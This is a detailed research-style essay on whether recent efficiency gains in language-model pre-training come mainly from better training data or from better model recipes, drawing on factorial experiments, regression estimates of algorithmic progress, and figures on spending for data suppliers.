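Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. The largest public model in the loss-to-loss comparisons, GPT-NeoX, took 6.4×10²² FLOP to train, several thousand times less than the largest current runs. The curves might move closer together or further apart at the scale of those runs.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on frontier models because developers do not disclose their training data. Outsiders can compare only finished models, which differ in data, architecture and later training. If one model is better at code and another at factual questions, the cause could be the pre-training data, reinforcement learning or the developer's choice of which users to serve.

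Similar strengths would not prove that gains from better data are equivalent to gains from more compute either. Developers draw on much of the same web, and the researcher Beren Millidge argues that they also tailor their data to the same benchmarks. If so, that alone would make their models' scores rise together.

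## Experiments that vary the model recipe and the data separately

Researchers can separate the effects of training text and model recipe by training small models that combine the two in ways no developer released, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. Beren Millidge proposed such an experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and two other people ran one a year later. They found that better data had saved more compute than better recipes, but the two savings don't multiply exactly, although calculations of effective compute treat them as if they do.

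### Factorial experiments

The simplest *factorial* experiment needs four models: an old and a new recipe, each trained on an old and a new corpus with the same compute. Suppose the model with the old recipe and old corpus scores 30 on some test, the new recipe alone raises the score to 33, and the new corpus alone raises it to 38. If both changes together raise it to 41, their effects are additive, and each change adds the same number of points with or without the other. If they raise it to 39 or 44 instead, the changes *interact*.

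In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used a larger design to test five recipe changes on a single web corpus. The baseline model had 51 million parameters and trained on 300 million tokens. Turning five changes on or off gives 32 possible combinations, and Sengupta trained a balanced set of 16 of them. That is enough to estimate each change's average effect and the interaction of each pair, as long as interactions among three or more changes are small. Sengupta trained each combination twice with different *seeds*, which set the random starting parameters and, in this experiment, also the stretch of text used.

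| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | −0.098 |
| Muon, a newer optimizer | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a running memory, in six of the eight attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate on the output of each attention layer | +0.002 |

The first gain is partly due to size, because the mixture-of-experts models had about three times as many parameters in total, though they did not use more per token.

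The gains were mostly additive. The largest interaction was between Muon and Gated DeltaNet. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without Gated DeltaNet and by 0.038 with it. Testing a single change can be misleading. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added to the plain baseline, but it gave no useful improvement when averaged over the 16 combinations.

The second seed was also important because Sengupta's first estimate of the random variation between runs, based on one seed, was almost six times too high. By that estimate, the gain from extra normalization looked like noise.

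### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) applied the factorial design to recipes and data together. They chose one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe includes the architecture, optimizer, starting parameters and training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

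OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, much like the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Newer corpora start from crawls of the whole web and filter them far more elaborately, for example with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han trained each recipe on each corpus at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own corpus.

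At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of progress gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 for better data and 3.7 for better recipes. The article describes this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but that ratio depends on the length of the period. If both continued to improve at the same pace for another six years, the multipliers would be 144 and 14, and the ratio would be more than 10. Counting doublings avoids this problem. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings of effective compute and recipes about 1.9, so data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the progress.

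The Pile and the GPT-NeoX recipe don't fit the trend across years. The Pile's position may be partly due to the tests, since the dataset contains many research papers and a lot of code, while OLMES mostly tests other things.

Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, especially for models this small, so Patel and Han trained with several seeds to get tighter error bars. Extra seeds show how much a score varies between runs, but not how much it would change with different tests. That change could be large, because benchmark-targeted filters can have a large multiplier on the tests they target and almost none on others. Some of the ten tests are also more informative than others at this scale. Ai2, which publishes OLMES, compared 25 corpora on the ten tests and found that two of the tests, MMLU and ARC-Easy, are highly predictable from runs with 10,000 times less compute.

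### The joint gain is smaller than the product

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, because a linear model that adds a recipe contribution to a corpus contribution explains 88% of the variance in scores. The linear model's typical error is still about a third of the overall spread in scores, and part of that error is noise.

If the two gains were also independent in compute, the gain from adopting both would be the product of the separate multipliers. But Patel and Han estimate the joint gain at 1.57× a year, which compounds to much less than that product.

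| | Per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better data alone | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Better recipes alone | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Product of the two | 1.88× | 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44× |
| Joint gain | 1.57× | 1.57⁶ ≈ 15× |

If the joint figure is right, a developer who already has the 2025 corpus gains only 1.25× (15/12.0) from also adopting the 2025 recipe. Multiplying the separate gains would overstate the total by a factor of three.

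The shortfall is consistent with the linear model's good fit, because effects that add in score multiply in compute only if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In the invented example below, a new recipe alone has a multiplier of 4 (two doublings) and a new corpus alone has a multiplier of 16 (four doublings). The points from the two changes add exactly in every row.

| Points per doubling with the old recipe and corpus | New recipe | New corpus | Both | Joint multiplier |
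|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | +2 | +4 | +6 | 64 |
| 1 for the first two doublings, then 2 | +2 | +6 | +8 | 32 |
| 2 for the first two doublings, then 1 | +4 | +6 | +10 | 256 |

Only the first row gives the product, 4 × 16 = 64. The second row has a shortfall like the one in the real experiment. Small models often produce this kind of curve on multiple-choice tests, because their scores stay close to chance at first and then rise faster.

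Noise could also explain much of the gap. The difference between 15 and 44 is about 1.6 doublings of compute, so if each doubling raises the average score by one point, an error of 1.6 points in that score is enough to produce it. An average yearly gain may also depend on the years in between, including the anomalous ones, while a comparison of 2019 with 2025 does not.

A third possible cause is extrapolation. A compute multiplier compares the budgets at which two curves reach the same score. If that score is the new combination's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a multiplier of 44 means the old combination would need 4.4×10²⁰ FLOP to match it. That is far beyond the largest run, so this estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If the score is instead the old combination's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same multiplier means the new combination reaches it at about 2.3×10¹⁷ FLOP, which is within the tested range.

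The two methods agree only if the multiplier is the same at every scale. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of 3.3×. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the previous year's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old algorithms would need only 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a gain of 2.5×.

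### Settings that suit one corpus and not another

There is also direct evidence that data and training settings interact. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing a corpus. One test trained a model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At the lower of two common learning rates, DCLM gave better results on both loss and benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better.

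Wang and Wu's team attribute the reversal to each corpus having its own best training settings. The usual practice of training on every corpus with identical settings therefore favours the corpus those settings suit. When the small model was trained with an extremely low learning rate, its ranking of the 23 corpora closely matched that of a carefully tuned model with 1 billion parameters (rank correlation above 0.95).

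The problem applies to any crossed experiment in which the settings come with the recipe. An old corpus might do better with an old recipe partly because that recipe's developers tuned it on similar text. This effect is unlikely to reverse a result as large as 12.0×, because the reversals Wang and colleagues demonstrate are between closely related corpora. It matters more when comparing neighbouring years or deciding whether the unexplained 12% of the variance is noise.

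### From 10¹⁹ FLOP to frontier training runs

The largest models in the crossed experiment used about a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which is consistent with the experiments in which the best filter became looser as compute grew. They add that frontier developers train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, so a strict filter would force them to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

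The baseline corpus would cause the opposite problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText has enough for a single pass. Patel and Han's multiplier therefore mostly measures quality, since neither side runs short of text. At the same ratio, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs almost 6 trillion tokens, or about 640 passes through OpenWebText. Repetition laws with a ceiling imply that most of those passes would add nothing, so the newer corpora would probably have no finite multiplier over OpenWebText. But their multiplier over unlimited text of OpenWebText's quality would probably be below 12.0.

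Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant. Its main contribution may have been to make large runs possible. As models, context lengths and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication between chips can become too slow. Better placement of normalization helps to keep training stable, and FlashAttention computes attention with far less movement of data in memory. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little benefit from such work, because the old recipe still runs well at that size. Measures of effective compute don't attribute the benefit to research either. If a new method lets a developer use 1,000 times as many chips, the increase appears as more training compute.

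It's also unclear how long the data gains can continue. Most of the newer corpora are different selections from the same finite crawl of the web, and each round of curation leaves less to improve. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can extend the supply, which they consider a crucial question. But they cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make many of these improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. Data progress might then speed up.

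The pace of pre-training progress has changed since the period they studied, which is a reason not to project the 2019–2025 rates forward. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. These figures reflect changes in compute, recipes and data together, so they don't show whether data still accounts for most of the gain.

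### Changing the algorithms on one corpus

Gundlach and colleagues did the complementary experiment, keeping the training text fixed and varying only the algorithms. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Compute multiplier |
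|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary embeddings instead of the original way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small and seem to be the same at every scale tested. Reverting four components at once barely changed the rate at which the Transformer's loss fell with compute. The exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 before.

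The combined gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the estimates for the four components predicts a 3.55× gain, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one part of a well-matched system with an older one does extra damage because the parts no longer fit together, and this inflates the estimated value of the newer part.

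Some of the shortfall comes from the method of measurement. Curves fitted across many model sizes give a combined gain of 1.33×, while individual training runs give 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×. Both results are below the product. The result from the fitted curves is below it by a factor of about 2.7, close to the factor of 3 between the joint gain and the product in Patel and Han's experiment, although one experiment uses loss and the other uses benchmarks.

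Together, the components that Gundlach's team tested and judged scale-invariant contributed less than 10×. The large gains came from two changes whose value grows with compute. One was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The other was the switch to Chinchilla proportions from an earlier scaling law, which recommended models too large for their training text. At the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3×10²² FLOP, the estimated contributions are 352× from Transformers, 3.7× from Chinchilla proportions and 2.6× from everything else. The first two account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. The 352× estimate is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

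These results help explain why recipes contributed so little in the crossed experiment. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest algorithmic gain came before the 2019 baseline. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive also implies that Chinchilla proportions save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget Patel and Han used.

Mixture-of-experts may be another gain that small experiments understate. Gundlach's team counts it as a constant 2×, based on earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, disputes this and cites two scaling studies in which the advantage grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰, and these estimates are hard to reconcile. If recipe gains grow with scale while the gains from filtering shrink, data could account for less than two-thirds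 of progress at the frontier, at least when measured against unlimited old text.

### The missing data term

Gundlach and colleagues took an estimate of at most 3× for the contribution of data from the literature and judged it highly uncertain. They left it out of their main total of 3,360× but included it in a rough total of 76× for small training runs. The estimate rests mainly on the study that introduced DCLM, in which most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. That study also claimed about 10× for its own new corpus. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues cite Patel and Han's result as a sign that newer corpora could have a larger effect.

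The older estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on published models, was 22,000×, or 6.5 times Gundlach's total. Some readers have attributed the gap to data, but it could also come from tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. In the discussion of a forum post of Millidge's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a co-author of the Gundlach paper disagreed that the gap must come from data. The co-author pointed out that the paper measures efficiency by loss, and that the relationship between loss and performance on tasks is not well understood. Another commenter suggested that better data is especially likely to improve performance on tasks. If so, data could have a small multiplier when measured by loss and a large one when measured by benchmarks.

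### Training speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, is another way to measure recipe gains on fixed data. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as they can. They all use the same eight-chip machine, and no model may use more than about 124 million parameters per token.

Hans Gundlach analysed the records and found that almost all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Faster software contributed only about 1.1×. He estimates that training efficiency grew about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30× in total, including the progress from the original GPT-2 to the contest's starting point. That yearly rate is much higher than the 1.24× for recipes in the crossed experiment.

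The speedrun contest probably overstates general progress. Contestants optimise for one loss target, one corpus and one model size, and the contest's founder has said some of the tricks are unlikely to work for larger models. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun data imply a gain of 6.8×, while Gundlach's experiments predict 2.9×. The crossed experiment, by contrast, uses complete published recipes, which may leave out good ideas their developers had not yet adopted.

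Because the contest fixes the corpus, estimates of the value of better data have to come from elsewhere. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with an estimated 100 billion tokens for the original. That suggests a data gain of 3× to 4×, and the same comparison for the smallest GPT-2 suggests about 10×.

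Part of that gain comes from the amount of text rather than its quality. GPT-2's corpus held roughly 9 billion tokens, so 100 billion training tokens would mean about 11 passes. For a model of that size, those passes would be equivalent to about 76 billion or 45 billion fresh tokens, depending on which of the two effective-data laws from the repetition experiments is used. Dividing by the 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu would give a quality gain of only about 1.5× to 2.5×. Gundlach guesses that better data quality at a fixed corpus size gives a gain of 2× to 4×, and he doubts that a result on HellaSwag applies to other tests.

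*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses informed guesses to break down a similar comparison. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about one six-hundredth of the cost. The post attributes 8× of that reduction to better data, 5× to learning algorithms, 2.5× to hardware-specific optimization and 6× to cheaper hardware. These factors were chosen to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they are not independent evidence for the split.

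## Estimates from released models and from spending on data

Controlled experiments use far less compute than the largest training runs. To estimate progress at that larger scale, researchers compare finished models from different years and work out how much of the improvement extra compute can explain. They attribute the rest to better methods, including better training data, so these studies estimate total software progress but don't show how much of it came from data.

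### What compute does not explain

A study of this kind needs three facts about each model: its release date, its training compute and its performance. One approach is to fit a formula such as

score = a + b·log₁₀C + c·t

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. Ten times as much compute adds b points, and a year of progress at the same compute adds c points. Compute efficiency then grows by a factor of 10^(c/b) a year. If tenfold compute adds 10 points and a year adds 7, for example, efficiency grows about fivefold a year.

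A better optimizer can raise c, but so can cleaner text, distillation from a larger model, and practice questions that resemble the test. Separating these effects would require adding a term for data quality to the formula, and few developers publish enough about their training data to estimate it.

In a 2026 survey of this literature, Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the other common approach "lines on a graph". The researcher picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it, and measures how quickly the compute they needed fell. With few models, the result can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to an annual gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better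 on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

Both approaches are difficult because compute and methods improved together. Statistical models like the one above also tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias one of Ho's estimates in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

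### Estimates since 2024

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection, Penn Treebank. For 231 models released up to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction in compute per year (1.8× to 6.3×). Pooling their ten best statistical models widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. The often-quoted total of 22,000× since 2014 extrapolates this trend, and the largest gain between any two models in the dataset is less than half that.

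Ho's survey also lists later estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Aaron Scher, and by Ho with a new group of co-authors.

| Study | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and new co-authors, 2025: main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| The same study: direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
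| The same study: simpler regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Scher's is an 80% interval, for example, and the range for the 2024 study is wider than the published interval because it uses updated data.

Scher's figure also measures something different. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* describes *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. A critic in the discussion of the paper objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a large advance on these two models.

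Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This estimate counts the compute for *post-training* (the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant). Over three years, the ends of the interval give total gains of 8× and 125,000×, so a forecast that uses only the central figure leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Even 10× a year is hard to explain by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although both are broadly similar Transformers. Patel and Han's crossed experiment estimated a joint gain of about 15× from six years of better recipes and data, and even multiplying the two separate gains gives only about 44×. Ho's rate could still be right, since the experiment left out post-training and its models were too small to benefit much from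 methods that work best at scale. But direct tests so far account for very little of the million-fold gain that rate implies.

The share of the remainder that comes from data also depends on how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues used loss, and the team said in a statement published by MIT CSAIL that this approach doesn't capture progress on tasks that developers can tune models to perform, like coding and mathematics. Curating a corpus to suit such tasks may do little to reduce loss on Wikipedia. The 2024 estimate may therefore include less progress from data than estimates based on benchmarks, which might be one reason most of the later figures are higher.

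### Attempts to split the remainder

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much each of several causes contributed to progress in image classification. They used *Shapley values*, which are each cause's average contribution when the causes are added one at a time in every possible order. According to Epoch AI's summary, about 45% of the improvement came from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. Over three-quarters of the algorithmic improvement came from using compute better, and the rest came from using data better.

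The same kind of analysis gives the opposite result for language models. Ho and colleagues attribute 16.8% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 to better use of data and 2.1% to better use of parameters. Most of the rest came from larger models and more text.

In a footnote to the Epoch AI survey, Ho later called this split weak evidence. The intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The estimate of total progress was much more stable.

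The Chinchilla formula helps explain why. Suppose a new recipe makes each parameter worth p old ones and each token worth q old ones. The earlier example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, had a loss of 2.530. The table shows the new loss, calculated with the refitted constants, for three recipes that all have a compute multiplier of 4.

| Value of a parameter (p) | Value of a token (q) | Loss |
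|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.394 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.374 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.389 |

Each recipe lowers the loss by about 0.14 to 0.16, which is easy to detect. The recipes differ from each other by at most 0.02, which is harder to detect in published results because the teams used different tokenizers and evaluation methods. Models with unusual ratios of tokens to parameters would make the recipes easier to tell apart, but only if those models did not also differ in other ways.

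Even a reliable split wouldn't isolate data quality. If a model needs half as many tokens, the text may be better or the training method may extract more from each token. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two with their model.

### Millidge's case for a third term

In August 2025, Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should add data to their usual two terms, compute and algorithms, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Ho considers this the best argument for the position. Millidge presents it as a judgement from experience in the field, without detailed evidence, so its parts are worth testing separately.

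Millidge compares Llama 2 and Qwen3, two families of open-weight models. He says their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs so much better that matching it would take orders of magnitude more compute, even with unlimited text of the kind used to train Llama 2. Nobody has done that training run. Qwen3's corpus is both larger and more closely matched to useful tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of data quantity and quality. A participant in the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes part of the efficiency of Qwen models to distillation or data labelling. The comparison makes it unlikely that architecture caused most of the difference, but it can't measure how much data contributed.

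Developers have also moved from ordinary web pages towards synthetic mathematics, code and questions that cover the skills benchmarks measure. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores, and to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. Llama 2 may know more than newer models about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests.

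Experimental evidence supports this. Benchmark-targeted ranking had a compute multiplier of 4.7 on the tests it targeted and about 1 on other tests. If developers' training data has become better matched to benchmarks in the same way, estimates based on benchmark scores include the resulting gains as general progress. How much this exaggerates progress depends on how far the skills transfer. Ho expects only a modest correction because models generalise to some extent, but says its size is hard to determine.

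Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. This spending is good evidence that developers expect the data to help, but it doesn't show how large the gain is, and it can't support a claim about progress before the spending began.

The crossed experiment, which favoured data by about two to one in doublings, is stronger evidence than anything in the original argument.

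### Byrnes's five categories

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes also gives data its own category. Byrnes says the post is a quick attempt by a non-expert, and most of its numbers are guesses.

| Category | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Changes to the learning algorithm after the Transformer | Under 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year |
| Methods that let models handle long documents | Important, but no number |
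| Optimizations for particular hardware | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
| Better data, including expert data and distillation | Almost certainly helps, but no number |
| New kinds of training and use, such as reinforcement learning and tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes's rate for learning algorithms is close to the 24% a year that Patel and Han measured for recipes. The agreement is only moderately reassuring because Byrnes's figure relies largely on equally small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

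Byrnes argues that the eight-month halving time is partly an artefact. Suppose developers adopt Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold as runs get larger, a fitted trend can still show another 10× of algorithmic progress.

A critic replied that the fit should show no progress if later models with the same compute are no better. That would be true in a dataset of only Transformers, but 127 of the 230 models in the relevant analysis by Ho and colleagues were other types, mostly older recurrent networks. Comparisons between architectures at different scales can therefore still affect the trend. The critic also accepted that the close link between release date and compute makes the results very noisy.

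Byrnes also doubts the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better methods give a gain of about 4× a year, because it may count some compute twice. Suppose a company trains at 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication between them lowers the figure to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers' 1.5× gain already appears to an outsider as higher training compute, so multiplying that compute by 1.5 again would exaggerate effective compute.

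Readers disagree about whether Amodei's 4× figure includes data. Byrnes thinks the wording excludes it, while a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* had assumed it was included, and quoted another writer who explicitly included better training datasets. If the figure does include data, a forecaster who adds a separate term for data would count it twice.

The most serious criticism is that data and algorithms are not separable. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games it played against itself, so its algorithm produced its training data. Mathematics problems with checkable answers became far more valuable once developers had a reinforcement learning method that could use them. If neither the problems nor the method alone raises a score, but together they add 10 points, Shapley values credit each with 5. That division is a convention, since removing either would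 lose all 10 points.

This objection applies most to reinforcement learning. For filtered web text, Patel and Han found that the gains in benchmark score from data and from recipes mostly add together, so a separate data term is reasonable there.

### Dollars as a unit

Data and compute can both be measured in money. A *cost multiplier* would be the cost of matching the new result with the old recipe, divided by the cost of the new recipe. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on compute and $200 million on expert data, and matching the result without the expert data would take $3 billion of compute. The compute multiplier is 3, but the cost multiplier is 3/1.2, or 2.5. If two later models reuse the data and all three split its cost equally, the first model's cost multiplier rises to about 2.8.

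Spending figures are much better for compute than for data. The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic give large totals for research or infrastructure, while the best public evidence on data spending comes from the companies that sell data. One of the largest is Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks and grade models' answers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

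| Item | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue | First half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Part from foundation-model companies | First half of 2026 | About $560 million |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion |
| OpenAI's research and development | 2025 | $19.18 billion |
| Part paid to Microsoft | 2025 | $10.59 billion |

The Anthropic figure comes from the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). TechSpot gives the OpenAI figures. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports on OpenAI's audited accounts.

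Mercor's sales to all its foundation-model customers thus equalled about 6% of one customer's bill for compute and infrastructure. Total spending on data is higher, because developers also buy from Scale AI, Surge AI and others and produce data themselves. Ho estimates that data-related costs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including reinforcement learning environments, are in the billions. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research in 2025 beyond what it paid Microsoft. This is a rough upper limit on its data spending, since it also covered researchers' pay and any other suppliers. Data is therefore a substantial cost, but almost certainly a much smaller one than compute.

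The gap between spending on compute and spending on data may be widening. Mercor earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its revenue was coming in at more than twice the 2025 rate. It expected its annual rate to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by the end of the year, which is roughly a doubling each year. Compute spending at the two leading developers grows 3× to 4× a year. Millidge had guessed that data spending was growing as fast as compute spending. Mercor's forecast growth is slower than that, although one supplier may not represent the market.

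Planned spending on compute is larger still. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI projects training costs of almost $440 billion by the end of the decade. Investors have also kept funding data suppliers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), the chief executive of Mercor, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, but has a commercial interest in that claim because Mercor sells such knowledge.

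Data can account for a large share of progress even if it accounts for a small share of spending. The public corpora that gave a 12× gain in the crossed experiment are free to download. If a developer divides its budget well, the last million dollars spent on data should improve its models about as much as the last million spent on compute, but the total gains from data and compute could still differ. Developers may also divide their budgets badly. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data suppliers, model developers have begun to calculate the return on data purchases by training with and without the purchased data, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. The results of those private tests would be better evidence of how much data contributes to progress than any spending total.

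### Data without a token count

Much of this money buys tasks, environments and *verifiers* for reinforcement learning, and the scaling-law formulas cannot represent these. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a shopping website or a computer terminal. A verifier checks whether the model has completed the task. The model tries many times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

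The developer decides how many tokens this produces. If a task description has 500 tokens and the model makes 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, training involves about 1.3 million tokens, nearly all of which the model wrote. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the tokens but adds no outside data. Replacing a faulty verifier with an accurate one adds no tokens but may determine whether the training works at all. Neither U, the number of unique tokens, nor η, the value of a token relative to fresh text, has a clear meaning here.

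Suppliers charge per piece of work. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one recorded sequence of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete workflow. Expert time is also expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters' advertisements that offer attorneys this rate.

Counting the tokens that experts write would barely reflect the money spent on them. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. At an assumed average of $100 an hour, that buys 4.1 million hours of work. If contractors wrote 500 words every hour, they would produce about 2.6 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of the 15 trillion that commercial models typically train on. Unless developers are wasting their money, these tokens are worth thousands of times more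 than ordinary ones for the tasks they cover.

A developer could still, in principle, calculate a compute multiplier by measuring how much more compute a model needs to reach the same score without the purchased environments. But the answer would depend on how capable the model already is, because the same environment can be nearly useless to a small model and valuable to a larger one. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of producing any success to learn from in 64 attempts, while a model that solves it once in 20 has a 96% chance.

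### Progress without more compute

Forecasters care about the source of software gains because compute may stop growing, for lack of money or power or because governments limit it. If most gains come from algorithms that work better at scale, those gains would slow too. Forethought illustrates this with estimates by Gundlach and colleagues. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic gains total about 21,400× if compute grows as it did, but only 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time is about seven months in the first case and 13 months in the second, where most of the gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

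Gains from data could behave differently from gains from scale-dependent algorithms. The advantage of a strict filter shrinks as training runs grow, so it lasts longer when compute stays constant. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation for recent progress than those algorithms, because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. This is some evidence for Ho's view, but better post-training methods could have had the same effect.

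Reinforcement learning data depends more on compute than curated text does. A model has to make attempts in every environment, so with a fixed budget, adding environments leaves fewer attempts for each or less compute for pre-training. Forethought considers it likely that this kind of training works better at larger scales but finds no conclusive evidence. Curated text is therefore the more plausible source of gains when compute is limited, though its gains also have the clearest upper limit.

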